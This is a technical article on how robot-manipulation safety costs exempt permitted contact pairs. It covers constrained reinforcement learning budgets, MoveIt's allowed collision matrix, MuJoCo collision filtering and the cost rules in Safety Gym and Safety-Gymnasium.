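# Permitted-contact lists in safety costs for robot manipulation

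## Contact costs and why some contacts must be exempt

Robot manipulation means grasping, carrying and placing objects, usually with an arm that ends in a gripper. Researchers often train manipulation robots by trial and error in simulation, and they count unsafe events during training so that the robot doesn't learn to reach a cup by sweeping plates off the table. Collisions are the obvious events to count. Counting every contact works well enough for a drone, which should not touch anything around it. But an arm has to touch objects to do its job, so the count would include successful grasps. Many designers therefore exempt specific contacts, such as fingers on the cup, and count the rest.

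### Links, contacts and the policy

A robot arm is a chain of rigid parts, called *links*, connected by joints. The forearm, the palm and each finger are links. A physics simulator moves the arm and everything around it forward in short time steps. At every step it must find which bodies touch, or a cup would sink through the table. *Rigid collision*, a documentation page for the simulator Genesis World, describes a search in two passes. A quick first pass puts a box around every shape and keeps the pairs whose boxes overlap. A slower second pass computes the exact points of contact for those pairs.

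The simulator outputs a table with a row for each contact. Each row lists the two shapes, the links they belong to, where they touch, how far they overlap and the force between them in newtons. MuJoCo, another simulator, keeps a similar table. A body can have several shapes attached, as MuJoCo's *Simulation* notes, so one finger pressed against one cup may fill several rows.

Two named bodies that touch at a given step form a *contact pair*. Examples are finger and cup, forearm and shelf, and cup and table, the last of which does not involve the robot. The contact table does not record the purpose of a contact, so a finger that closes on a cup and a finger that knocks it over produce rows with the same two names.

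The *policy* is the trained program that turns what the robot senses into motion. General-purpose robots now often use a *vision-language-action (VLA) policy*, which Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* as a single network. It takes camera images, a written instruction and sometimes joint readings, and outputs commands such as gripper velocities or joint torques. Most VLA policies learn by imitation, which means training pushes their actions towards those in recorded demonstrations. That objective has no term for what the arm hits on the way. The policy also does not receive the simulator's contact table as an input. Researchers use the table to score the robot in training and in tests, and an exemption is a rule about that score.

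### A cost kept apart from the reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to collect more of it. The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. For instance, *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) sets a penalty of 3.0 for hitting the ground or the robot's own body and 1.5 for hitting objects in the scene.

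Choosing the size of the penalty is the hard part. *ContactRL* (2025) trained an arm to work in contact with a person, with a force limit of 50 newtons. The arm exceeded the limit in 52% of trials when it was rewarded only for reaching its target. Adding a safety term to the reward reduced that to 13%, but weighting safety too heavily made the motions overly conservative.

Finding penalty sizes that work gets much harder as requirements are added. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view, staying off lava and not running out of energy. They tried seven penalty sizes per requirement. When the marker was the only requirement, the agent met it with all seven sizes, and with many of them it also did the task well. With the marker and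 lava requirements together, two of the 49 agents they trained met both and still did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents they trained did.

The alternative is to keep two separate numbers, a split that later benchmarks took over from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). The reward measures the task. The *safety cost* is a number per step that measures unsafe behaviour, for example 1 if the robot is hitting something and 0 if it isn't. The designer then states how much cost is acceptable instead of how much a collision should hurt. The formal name for this setup is a constrained Markov decision process, and the problem it poses is

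$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le b$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R$ is its expected total reward in an episode (one attempt at the task), $J_C$ is its expected total safety cost in an episode, and $b$ is the *budget*. The budget limits only the average cost, so a single episode can exceed it. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of training, counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, a safe policy can average nearly 25 unsafe steps per episode.

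To solve the problem, most training code does put the cost back into the reward, but with a price that moves. The policy trains on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ is a number called the multiplier. Every so often the code measures the average cost of the current policy and updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b)\bigr)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. When the robot is over budget, $\lambda$ rises and unsafe steps are penalized more heavily. When it is under budget, $\lambda$ falls, but never below zero. OpenAI compares this to a fine for car crashes that rises until crashing is no longer worthwhile. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that $\lambda$ adds up all past excess, so it keeps rising as long as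 the robot is even slightly over budget. It also tends to overshoot, and they show training runs in which the cost and the multiplier oscillate throughout.

### The cost floor

Suppose the cost is 1 at every step in which any link touches anything. To pick up a cup, the robot has to close its fingers on it, lift it and hold on. At 20 steps a second, three seconds of holding makes 60 charged steps, and no amount of skill gets rid of them. Call this number $k$. The *cost floor*, the lowest cost with which the robot can complete the task at all, is then at least $k$. (Training code commonly gives later steps less weight. That makes the floor smaller without removing it.)

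If $k$ is larger than $b$, no policy that reliably picks up the cup can stay within the budget. The budget limits the average cost, and a policy that succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its episodes has an expected cost of at least $p \times k$, so it can stay within budget only if $p$ is at most $b/k$. With a budget of 25 and a floor of 60, it can succeed in at most five of every twelve episodes. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to act at random. Here it would randomly pick up the cup in five of every twelve episodes on average and leave it alone in the rest, which is not the behavior the budget was meant to produce.

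Training may well do worse than that. Suppose a successful grasp earns a reward of 10, $\alpha$ is 0.001 and $\lambda$ starts at zero. While the robot grasps every time, it is 35 over budget, so each update adds 0.035 to $\lambda$. The grasp is worth $10 - 60\lambda$, which is 1.6 after four updates and −0.5 after the fifth. Standing still is worth zero, so it is now the better policy. Once the robot stands still, the cost falls to zero, which is under budget, and $\lambda$ starts to fall. In theory the robot then goes back to grasping and the cycle repeats. In practice a network that has learned to keep its gripper away from objects stops producing successful grasps to learn from, and may not relearn to grasp.

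This failure is easy to miss because only the success rate reveals it. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) shows that the learned penalty multipliers grow without bound if no policy can meet the constraints, which an engineer would notice. But a robot can nearly always do nothing, and doing nothing stays within any positive cost limit. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that the multipliers of an optimal solution stay bounded whenever some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. The multipliers therefore need not diverge, and the cost curve drops below the limit as it should.

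With a budget of zero, which "no collisions" seems to imply, no policy's cost can fall below the budget, so the update can never lower $\lambda$. Every touch during training, needed or not, therefore permanently raises the penalty for all later touches.

*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "unsolvable constraint tasks" for this general problem, in which an agent can do the task but cannot meet the threshold because somebody set it wrongly. The paper's method treats the constraint as soft and adjusts the multiplier's learning rate to seek a good compromise between reward and violations. Calian and colleagues tested it on balancing and walking, where a violation is undesirable but not catastrophic. It is much less attractive for grasping, because a compromise between reward and total contact still penalizes a finger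 touching the cup and a forearm touching a vase at the same rate.

### Why a bigger budget does not help

The other easy fix, raising $b$, leaves room for unwanted contact because the budget limits only the total number of contact steps. Suppose the grasp needs 60 steps and the budget is set at 65 to leave five for accidents. A policy that succeeds half the time uses an average of 30 steps for grasping, which leaves 35 per episode for hitting other things. A policy that always succeeds but places the cup a second sooner frees 20 steps, which it can use to lean its forearm on the shelf.

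The problem with a single contact budget gets worse when one policy has to follow many instructions, as a VLA policy does. Picking up a cup may need 20 steps of contact, while wiping a table may need 200. A single average budget large enough for wiping allows far more contact than picking up the cup needs.

Basing the budget on an existing policy's cost does not solve the problem either. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained VLA policies with the multiplier update and set $b$ to 20% of the cost that a policy trained without constraints had settled at. That rule is sensible if the cost covers only avoidable events. But if it covered every contact, and contacts the task needs made up more than a fifth of the unconstrained policy's total, no policy could succeed reliably within the budget.

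Exempting the finger-and-cup pair deals with both problems. The minimum cost drops from 60 to zero, or to the cost of any other contact the task requires. The budget can then be set to five, which allows five steps of contact the task doesn't require.

### Two opposite errors

A contact cost that exempts only some contacts can go wrong by penalizing contact that the task needs or by exempting contact that does harm.

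If the safety cost includes contact that the task requires, the robot again has a minimum cost it can't avoid when it completes the task. For example, a permitted-contact list might include the fingers touching a cup but omit the door of the cupboard that holds it. Every step spent pulling the door then adds to the cost. If opening the door takes 40 steps of contact and the budget allows only five, the multiplier will raise the penalty until the robot learns to leave the cupboard shut.

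An exemption can easily cover harmful contact because it applies to a pair of bodies, regardless of how they interact. *SafeBimanual* (2025) examined 1,320 demonstrations from 65 tasks for two-armed robots, looking for harm caused by the two arms working together. Over 96.2% of the unsafe interactions fell into five categories. In two of these, grippers damage the *target object* (the object the task tells the robot to handle), either when one gripper pokes it or when two grippers tear it while both are holding it. A rule that exempts all contact between gripper and target object would assign no safety cost to either.

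Penalizing needed contact is also more likely to be noticed than exempting harmful contact, because it lowers the success rate, which people watch. Exempting harmful contact lowers the safety cost, which looks like progress. To find this error, someone has to watch the robot or measure something other than the cost, such as force or damage.

### Pair lists and forbidden lists

Designers can specify exemptions in two ways, and the choice matters most for objects they did not anticipate. A *permitted pair* is a contact pair that the safety cost does not penalize. A *pair list* is the set of permitted pairs, and every contact outside it is penalized. A *forbidden list* instead names the contacts or objects to penalize, and everything else is exempt.

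*SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark that checks simulated manipulation for safety violations, uses a pair list. The permitted contacts include those between the robot and the object it is manipulating, and between the robot and the handle of a door that the task mentions. Among the contacts it considers, the benchmark forbids any that match none of the permitted classes. It has no force threshold, so it treats a light brush the same as a blow. A forbidden list for a kitchen, by contrast, might name only the walls, the stove and the knife block.

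Suppose a jar of jam is next to the cup, and neither list mentions jars. Under the pair list, touching the jar adds to the safety cost. That is right if the jar is a *bystander object*, a movable thing that the task does not ask the robot to touch, but wrong if the robot can only reach the cup by moving the jar aside. Under the forbidden list, the robot can push the jar off the shelf without affecting its score. Gaps in a pair list therefore tend to penalize contact that the task needs, while gaps in a forbidden list tend to exempt harmful contact.

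The pair list looks like the better default for a safety measure, since its gaps tend to show up as failed tasks. It takes more work, though, because each new task can need new entries. A designer whose training run has just failed because the list omitted a door handle will be tempted to add "gripper on anything", which would exempt contact with the knife block as well as the door handle.

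## How a list of permitted contact pairs is written and evaluated

A pair list can be as short as two entries, such as (finger, mug) and (finger, drawer handle). At every simulation step, a small function compares the list with the simulator's contact table and returns the safety cost for that step. The function mostly converts the table's rows into the names used on the list, and an error in that conversion can change the cost as much as a wrong entry in the list.

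### From the contact table to a cost

The function first has to separate real touches from other rows, because MuJoCo's table can include shapes that have not met. The *gap* setting, described in MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, adds rows for shapes that are close together but exert no force on each other. Another setting stops fast objects from passing through thin ones between two steps, and it can add a row one step before the surfaces meet. A function that counts every row may therefore penalize the robot for passing near a glass. Skipping rows with zero force removes the near misses that *gap* adds.

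Simulated shapes can also touch where the real objects would not. For collisions, MuJoCo replaces each mesh (a surface made of small triangles) with its convex hull, the smallest enclosing shape with no dents or holes. A mug loaded as a single mesh has its opening and handle loop filled in, so a finger that reaches through the handle counts as pressing into the mug. To avoid this, the designer has to build the mug from several convex pieces attached to one body.

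The mug may now consist of a dozen shapes. To avoid needing a list entry for each one, the function replaces each shape in a row with the link or object it belongs to. Some software also accepts names that cover several links. Viam's *Allow specific frames to collide* describes a motion planner in which "my-arm" covers every link of the arm, while "my-arm:upper_arm_link" covers only the upper arm link. The shorter name saves typing, but it also exempts links that the designer may not have thought about.

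Some contact sensor setups do not report pairs. The *Contact Sensor* page for Isaac Lab, a robot simulation framework, shows one sensor covering a robot's two hind feet. The sensor returns the total force on each foot, but not what the foot is touching. Isaac Lab can separate the force by the object touched only when a sensor covers a single body, so a designer who wants to exempt contact between a finger and a mug but penalize contact between the forearm and a shelf needs a separate sensor for each link.

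Next, the function puts the two names in a fixed order, because simulators don't always list the robot first. MJX, a version of MuJoCo for hardware accelerators, orders each pair by shape type, so whether the finger or the mug comes first depends on the shapes used to model them. If the list contains (finger, mug) and the table contains (mug, finger), a naive comparison finds no match and penalizes the grasp. Sorting the names in each pair alphabetically solves this, and storing every list entry in both orders works equally well.

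Sorting also makes duplicates easy to remove. A box lying flat on a plane can fill four rows in MuJoCo, one for each contact point, and all four should become a single pair.

The function then drops pairs that have nothing to do with the robot, such as a glass and the table it stands on, which touch at every step. The simplest rule keeps only pairs that include a robot link. A stricter rule also keeps pairs that include the *held object* (an object in the robot's grasp), because a robot can break a glass with the mug it is carrying.

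Finally, the function looks up each remaining pair. A pair on the permitted list adds no cost, and any other pair is penalized by default. The same code with the default reversed implements a forbidden list. A misspelled name leaves the intended entry out of either kind of list. Writing "fingr" in a permitted list penalizes the robot for its grasp, and writing "stvoe" in a forbidden list lets it hit the stove without penalty. Viam's planner avoids this by raising an error that lists the existing names when a name matches none of them.

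In an invented example, the contact table for one step has seven rows: four between a finger and pieces of a mug, two between the forearm and a shelf, and one between a glass and the table. Mapping, sorting and removing duplicates leaves three pairs: finger–mug, forearm–shelf and glass–table. Glass–table is excluded because it doesn't include the robot. Finger–mug is on the list but forearm–shelf isn't, so the cost of the step is 1.

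### Counting pairs or flagging steps

Let $K_t$ be the set of contact pairs that remain at step $t$ after the function has dropped the irrelevant ones, and let $P$ be the pair list. The cost can be the number of contact pairs outside the list:

$$c_t^{\text{count}} = \lvert K_t \setminus P \rvert$$

Or it can be a flag, which is 1 if there is any such pair and 0 if there is none:

$$c_t^{\text{flag}} = \min\bigl(1,\; \lvert K_t \setminus P \rvert\bigr)$$

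The cost of an episode is the sum of either quantity over all its steps.

The count grows with the number of simultaneous collisions, which is usually what a designer wants, but it also grows with the number of names the function uses for the robot's parts. If a robot hand with 16 links rests on a shelf, the count can reach 16 per step when each link has its own name, but it is 1 when the whole hand shares one name. A budget that suits one naming scheme can therefore be far too loose or tight for the other, even though the physical contact is the same.

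The flag doesn't have this problem, but collisions after the first in a step don't add to the cost. If the forearm is already leaning on the shelf, for example, knocking over a glass in the same step leaves the cost unchanged.

The results of both formulas depend on how often the function runs. A simulator may take several physics steps for each policy action, and a function that reads the table only after the last step misses any collision that began and ended before that step.

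### MoveIt's allowed collision matrix

Motion planners used lists of permitted pairs years before Safety Gym appeared in 2019. A motion planner searches for a path before the robot moves and rejects any arm position in which something collides, so without exemptions it would reject every grasp. MoveIt, an open-source planning framework, stores its exemptions in an *allowed collision matrix*, a table that can hold an entry for any two links or objects.

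MoveIt's *collision_detection::AllowedCollision Namespace Reference* defines three values for an entry:

- NEVER: if the two bodies touch, the arm position counts as a collision.
- ALWAYS: the two bodies may touch, and the planner does not need to compute whether they do.
- CONDITIONAL: a test written by the programmer looks at each contact and accepts or rejects it.

A conditional test could, for instance, accept a finger on a mug's handle and reject one on its rim. The code in *fcl/src/collision_common.cpp* (Sucan and Pan, 2011) applies the matrix during collision checking. For a conditional pair, it computes all the contact points and reports a collision if the test rejects any of them.

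A safety cost can use the same three values. It penalizes contact between pairs marked NEVER, exempts pairs marked ALWAYS, and penalizes contact between pairs marked CONDITIONAL only if the test rejects it. In a simulator, the test can also use force and timing, which a purely geometric planner can't supply.

#### Defaults for single objects

Writing an entry for every pair is tedious, so MoveIt also lets programmers give a single object a default. Sucan and Jones (2011), in *collision_matrix.cpp*, wrote the lookup. It first searches for an entry for the exact pair. If there is none, the result depends on the defaults of the two objects:

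| Defaults the two objects have | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither has one | No entry, so the planner checks the pair and treats contact as a collision |
| Only one has one | That default applies |
| Both have one, and at least one is NEVER | NEVER |
| Both have one, none is NEVER, at least one is CONDITIONAL | CONDITIONAL |
| Both are ALWAYS | ALWAYS |

If both defaults are CONDITIONAL, a contact has to pass both tests. When two defaults conflict, the stricter one applies. Problems arise when only one object has a default. If a programmer gives a mug the default ALWAYS and the robot's links have no defaults, every link may touch the mug, including the forearm.

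On a robotics forum, one practitioner explained how to let a robot's fingers touch an object it had to handle, using a button as his example. He added the button to the matrix with a default that allowed contact, but noted that this let all the robot's links touch it, when he wanted only the fingers to. He called that bad, but couldn't get it to work any other way. Explicit NEVER entries for the other links would have narrowed the exemption, since the code reads explicit entries first, but this requires an additional entry for every link that must not touch the button.

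Objects added after the list is written cause a different problem. mplib's *collision_detection* documents a planning library that imitates MoveIt's matrix. Its command for permitting contact between one object and all others covers only the objects that exist when it runs, while a default also covers objects added later. In a training environment that puts new objects on the table in each episode, the command can leave needed contacts off the list, and a default can permit contact with objects that nobody considered.

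MoveIt also uses "enabled" in two opposite senses. In the file that describes a robot, it marks a pair that the planner checks for collisions, while in the messages that MoveIt programs exchange, it marks a pair that may touch. Someone who copies entries from one to the other without noticing the difference will reverse the list. The robot's file can also list the same pair as both enabled and disabled. Sucan and Jones's code applies the disabled pairs last, so the pair is exempt from checking.

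Conditional entries are lost when one program sends the list to another, because the messages hold only yes-or-no values. The code exports every CONDITIONAL entry as "not allowed", so a planner that receives the message may reject a good grasp, but it won't accept a contact that the original test would have rejected.

#### Touch links for a grasped object

After a grasp, a program can tell MoveIt to attach the object to the robot, so that the planner moves the two together. It does this with an *AttachedCollisionObject* message from ROS (the Robot Operating System, a set of software tools for robots). The message's *touch_links* field lists the links that may touch the attached object. The link that carries the object is included by default.

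This list is separate from the matrix. Sucan and Pan's code checks the matrix first and touch_links second, and permission from either is enough. A link named in touch_links may therefore touch the object even if the matrix marks that pair NEVER. A printout of the matrix omits these exemptions, so it may not show every contact MoveIt permits.

The separate list does have the advantage that its exemptions end when the program detaches the object from the robot. An entry in the matrix stays until somebody removes it, so the planner could keep allowing the robot to bump into a mug it has already put down.

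Objects attached to the same link may also touch each other. The MoveIt 2 version of the code, Sucan and Pan's *collision_common.cpp* (2011), also allows contact between objects attached to different links if one object's touch_links includes the other. This is useful when a robot must bring together two parts held in different grippers.

Neither version exempts the attached object from contact with the rest of the scene. If a program attaches a mug that is still on a table, and their shapes touch, the planner detects a collision between them. The programmer has to permit that pair too, or the mug can't leave the table. A safety cost that penalizes the held object's contacts needs the same entry.

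#### Lists in a current planner

Viam's planner uses a plain list of allowed pairs, which a programmer passes with each request to move. Listing the gripper and the target object lets the planner complete a grasp while still checking every other pair. The list applies only to that request, so the programmer doesn't have to remove the exemption afterwards.

According to Viam, the most common reason to use the list is to keep the robot's own arm from being treated as an obstacle, rather than to allow grasping. If a camera can see the arm, the obstacle-detection software may report it as an obstacle, and the planner then won't move the arm because it seems to collide with itself. Viam suggests permitting contact between the arm and the camera's detections, which usually means anything the camera detects. This lets the robot move, but it also permits contact with real obstacles that the camera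 detects. An entry that named only the false detection would be safer, if the software could identify it.

Viam also warns against adding entries just to make a plan succeed. Often an obstacle has been modelled too large or in the wrong place, and correcting the model is the better fix. The same applies to a safety cost. If a policy keeps incurring a cost for contact between the robot's palm and a mug, it is worth checking the mug's collision shape before exempting the palm.

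### Exempting a pair from the cost or from the physics

An ALWAYS entry lets a planner skip computing contacts for a pair of bodies. This is harmless in a planner that only checks geometry and does not simulate forces. In a physics simulator, skipping the computation changes how the bodies move. MuJoCo uses its list of contacts to compute the contact forces between bodies, so if a pair never gets onto that list, no contact force keeps the two bodies apart, and they pass through each other.

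A designer who wants forearm–shelf contact to go unpenalized can therefore have the cost function skip the pair or have the simulator stop detecting it. In MuJoCo's model files, the *exclude* element does the latter. It takes two body names and switches off collisions between every shape of one body and every shape of the other. The Newton physics simulator reads a similar list, *filteredPairs*, which removes pairs of shapes from collision detection. These lists look just like a list of permitted pairs, but their effect is very different.

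| | Pair exempt from the cost | Pair removed from collision detection |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force between the bodies | Yes | None |
| Row in the contact table | Yes | None |
| Safety cost for the pair | 0 | 0 |

The safety cost is zero whether a contact pair is permitted or its collisions are disabled in the simulator, so the cost can't be used to tell which was done. Mistakenly disabling collisions between the fingers and the mug is easy to notice, because the fingers close through the mug and the robot never lifts anything. Disabling them between the forearm and the shelf is much harder to notice. The policy can learn to reach an object by moving the forearm through the shelf, which raises the success rate and adds no safety cost. A real robot that repeated the motion would hit the shelf.

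A researcher can change the list later and recompute the cost from saved contacts if the simulator recorded forearm–shelf contacts and the cost only ignored them. This isn't possible if the simulator never detected those contacts, and the policy will also have learned to move in a world where the forearm can pass through the shelf.

Filtering is sometimes the right choice, because neighbouring links often overlap slightly in a simplified robot model and the simulator would otherwise report them as permanently touching. MuJoCo therefore ignores contact by default between shapes on the same body, and between a body and the parent it is directly attached to (unless that parent is the fixed world). As a result, if the forearm folds back against the upper arm and the two are neighbours in the model, the table has no row for that contact, so the safety cost can't penalize it. A designer who needs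 one such contact can name the two shapes in an explicit *pair* element, which bypasses this filter.

MuJoCo has another filter that people can easily inherit without knowing. Each shape has two whole numbers, *contype* and *conaffinity*, whose binary digits act as switches. Two shapes can collide only if a switch that is on in one shape's contype is also on in the other's conaffinity. Both numbers are 1 unless somebody changes them, so normally all shapes can collide. But if someone set both numbers to 0 for the forearm in a downloaded robot model, the forearm passes through everything, and its safety cost is always zero. (An explicit *pair* element bypasses this filter too.)

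Before training, the designer can tell the two operations apart by placing the forearm so that it overlaps the shelf and checking that the table contains the pair with a force above zero. Logging the permitted contacts instead of discarding them also helps, because every successful grasp should show contact between finger and mug. If one doesn't, something is wrong with the collision settings or the names.

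### A mug beside a glass

The invented numbers below show how these choices affect the cost. A robot lifts a mug that stands beside a glass. The function groups both fingers under the name "finger", and the count for each pair is the number of steps in which the two touch. All contacts between the mug and the table or glass happen while the robot is holding the mug. The last four columns show the cost under four different rules.

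| Contact pair | Steps | Charge every robot contact | Exempt the mug for every link | Exempt only finger–mug | Exempt only finger–mug and mug–table, and charge the held mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| finger–mug | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| palm–mug | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| forearm–glass | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| finger–table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mug–table | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mug–glass | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
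| **Total** | | **46** | **3** | **6** | **10** |

Suppose the budget is 5 and every episode goes like this one. The robot passes only if the designer exempts the mug for every link. With that exemption, it passes even though its forearm and the mug both hit the glass, because the forearm's two steps count but stay within the budget, and the mug's four steps don't count.

If every robot contact counts toward the safety cost, the episode fails, because the 40 steps of unavoidable contact between finger and mug alone cost eight times the budget.

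Exempting only finger–mug contact fails the episode, but only because the palm also touches the mug. A robot that holds a mug deep in its hand has to touch it with the palm, so the designer may add palm–mug to the list. The total then drops from 6 to 3 and the episode passes, even though the robot still hits the glass with the mug. No change to the exemptions for robot links will make that contact count. In this episode, permitting the finger and palm gives the same result as permitting every link. The two rules differ only when another part of the robot touches the mug, for example when the forearm shoves it aside.

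Counting the held mug's contacts toward the cost reveals the remaining contact with the glass. With palm–mug contact also permitted, the total is 7 steps, six of which are contacts with the glass. This is probably the most useful total here, because it is over budget and nearly all of it comes from contact the robot should have avoided.

This rule depends on the mug–table entry, though. Without that entry, the total would rise from 10 to 22, because the 12 steps in which the mug touches the table would also count. Some of that contact is unavoidable, since the mug starts on the table.

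The function also has to determine when the mug counts as held. MoveIt receives an explicit message that attaches the object to the robot. A simulated grasp may be only fingers pressing on the mug, so the designer needs a rule, such as treating the mug as held whenever both fingers touch it. Under that rule, if the robot knocks the mug into the glass before grasping it, the mug isn't held and the function doesn't penalize the contact between mug and glass.

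All these totals use the count. With the flag, they depend on how many contacts happen in the same steps. Under the rule that charges the held mug but not its contact with the table, the flag gives a total of 10 if no two charged contacts happen in the same step. If the palm, forearm and finger–table contacts all happen during the four steps when the mug touches the glass, the total is 4 and the episode passes. So a designer who switches from the count to the flag also has to reconsider the budget.

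## Exemptions in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

The older benchmarks Safety Gym (2019) and its successor Safety-Gymnasium (2023) mostly use forbidden lists, and attach the cost to objects instead of contact pairs. For example, touching a pillar adds to the safety cost, but touching the box in a pushing task does not.

In OpenAI's Safety Gym, simulated robots move around a flat area to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe its three robots: Point, which drives and turns; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. None of them has a gripper. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, moved these tasks to newer simulation software and added more robots, including a pair of human-like hands and an arm on a mobile base.

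### How each object adds to the cost

Five kinds of object can add cost in Safety Gym: pillars, vases, hazards, buttons and gremlins (small objects that move around on their own). The task designer decides which kinds do. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects*, this decision is a setting called *is_constrained*, which is False by default. If a designer adds a new kind of object and forgets to change the setting, the robot can hit that object without adding cost.

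Safety-Gymnasium calls the robot "the agent". The main rules are:

- **Pillars** are large fixed cylinders. Touching one adds a fixed amount.
- **Vases** are small blocks that stand for fragile objects. They can add cost in three ways: a fixed amount for contact, an amount proportional to the vase's speed once it passes a threshold, and an amount proportional to how far the vase has moved, again past a threshold.
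- **Hazards** are circles on the ground that the agent can drive over. They add more cost the further in the agent goes.

For a hazard of radius $r$, with the agent at distance $d$ from its centre, Safety-Gymnasium gives the cost as

$$c = w\,(r - d) \quad \text{if } d \le r, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $w$ is a weight that the designer sets. With $w = 1$ and a radius of 0.3, the cost is zero at the edge, 0.1 a third of the way in and 0.3 at the centre. Ji and colleagues used a budget of 25 in their experiments. Under this formula, that budget would let an agent spend 250 steps a third of the way into the hazard, compared with 25 steps if every step inside cost 1.

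The speed rule for vases can detect harm that a contact rule misses, because a vase may keep sliding after the agent stops touching it. Under the displacement rule, a vase that the agent has pushed across the room would add cost at every remaining step, because it stays there. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom*, the second level of the Goal task enables only the contact and speed rules by default. An agent can therefore move a vase a long way and incur no further cost once it stops touching the vase and the vase stops moving.

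By default, Safety Gym replaces each of these amounts with 1 if it is above zero. Ji and colleagues object that this loses information, since knocking a vase away at high speed should cost more than nudging it. If the contact and speed weights are both 1 and the speed threshold is very low, a step in which the agent touches a vase that moves at 0.1 costs 1.1, and a step in which the vase moves at 1.0 costs 2. Safety Gym's default gives both steps a cost of 1.

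They also object to limiting the total to 0 or 1 when several objects add cost at once. Safety Gym provides a separate cost for each kind of object, so a researcher could set one budget for vases and another for pillars. But Ray and colleagues combined all the costs into a single flag in their experiments.

Graded costs distinguish light contact from hard contact better, but they make the budget harder to interpret. A budget of 25 could mean a few violent collisions or a long time near the edge of a hazard, rather than 25 unsafe steps.

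### What the agent may touch for free

The Goal, Button and Push tasks each have a level 0 with no costs and two harder levels. The table shows which objects add cost in five of the harder versions, according to Safety-Gymnasium's pages on the three tasks.

| Task and level | Adds cost | Free to touch |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 8 hazards | 1 vase |
| Goal 2 | 10 hazards, 10 vases | – |
| Button 1 | 4 hazards, 4 gremlins, 3 wrong buttons | the goal button |
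| Push 1 | 2 hazards | the box, 1 pillar |
| Push 2 | 4 hazards, 4 pillars | the box |

#### The goal button and its timer

In Button tasks, the environment highlights one of four buttons as the goal. The agent receives a reward for touching the goal button and a cost for touching any other button. After each success, the environment picks a new goal, so the exempt button changes during the episode.

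Just after the agent presses the correct button, it is still touching that button, which has usually become a wrong one. To avoid penalizing this contact, Safety-Gymnasium uses a timer that starts at 10 and drops by 1 at each step. Touching a wrong button adds cost only when the timer is at zero. The agent also can't observe any buttons until then, so it can't yet head for the next goal.

The timer exempts all four buttons, although only the one the agent has just pressed needs a grace period. If a wrong button is close to the goal button, the agent can press the goal button and then drive over the wrong one without adding cost. An agent that presses 20 goal buttons in an episode gets 200 steps in which no button adds cost. The rule also has no term for force or speed, so it doesn't limit how hard the agent hits the goal button.

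Exempting the goal button keeps a required contact out of the cost, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce a useful policy. Ji and colleagues trained the Car robot on Button 1. Without constraints, it earned an average reward of 15.74 at a cost of 399. With a method that adjusts the penalty multiplier during training, the cost fell to 12, within the budget of 25, but the reward fell to 0.11. On Goal 1, the same method kept 14.57 of the unconstrained reward of 32.57. Button 1 also has gremlins, which Goal 1 lacks, so these results don't show how much of the difference is due to the wrong buttons.

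#### The box that the agent must push

The agent can't do the Push task without touching the box, and *FreeGeom* lists the box's constraints as "Nothing". The agent earns reward for getting closer to the box and for moving the box closer to the goal. It can push gently or ram the box at full speed, using any part of its body. Ray and colleagues mention that Point has a small square on its front that helps it push, but no rule requires the agent to use it.

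The exemption also covers what the box does to its surroundings. In Push 2, a pillar adds cost only when the agent touches it, so the agent can drive the box into a pillar without adding cost as long as it doesn't touch the pillar itself. It can also push the box through a hazard, because the hazard formula uses the agent's distance from the centre. A cost that excludes collisions between a held mug and other objects has the same gap. The gap matters less in Push because the box and the pillars don't represent anything fragile.

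#### The vase that costs nothing

Safety-Gymnasium describes Goal 1 as reaching the goal while "circumventing" hazards and a vase, but adds that the vase does not count towards the cost. The agent can therefore drive straight through the vase or push it around for the whole episode without penalty, so a low cost on Goal 1 does not show whether a policy avoids the vase.

Because Goal 1 includes a vase, even though it adds no cost, its observations are the same size as those of Goal 2. The agent senses each kind of object through its own set of 16 distance readings, which gives 48 numbers in both levels. A network trained on one level can therefore run on the other without changes to its inputs. However, an agent trained on Goal 1 may not avoid the ten vases that add cost in Goal 2, because it had no reason to avoid vases during training.

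Push 1 treats its single pillar in the same way. So does level 1 of Safety-Gymnasium's *BuildingPush*, a more realistic-looking version of the task set on a construction site, where the robot may hit the one oil drum without adding cost. Level 2 has four drums that add cost on contact.

### Does it matter which part of the robot touches?

None of the documented contact costs depends on which part of the robot touches the object. The rules for pillars, vases and buttons refer to "the agent" as a whole, and Ray and colleagues describe Safety Gym's costs in the same way. If Doggo brushes a pillar with a foot, it incurs the same cost as if it runs into the pillar with its torso.

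The written rules don't specify whether two feet on the same pillar count once or twice, although this would make no difference under Safety Gym's default cost of 0 or 1. They also don't specify which point on the robot the hazard distance is measured from. If it is the middle of the torso, Doggo could stand with its front feet inside a hazard and incur no cost.

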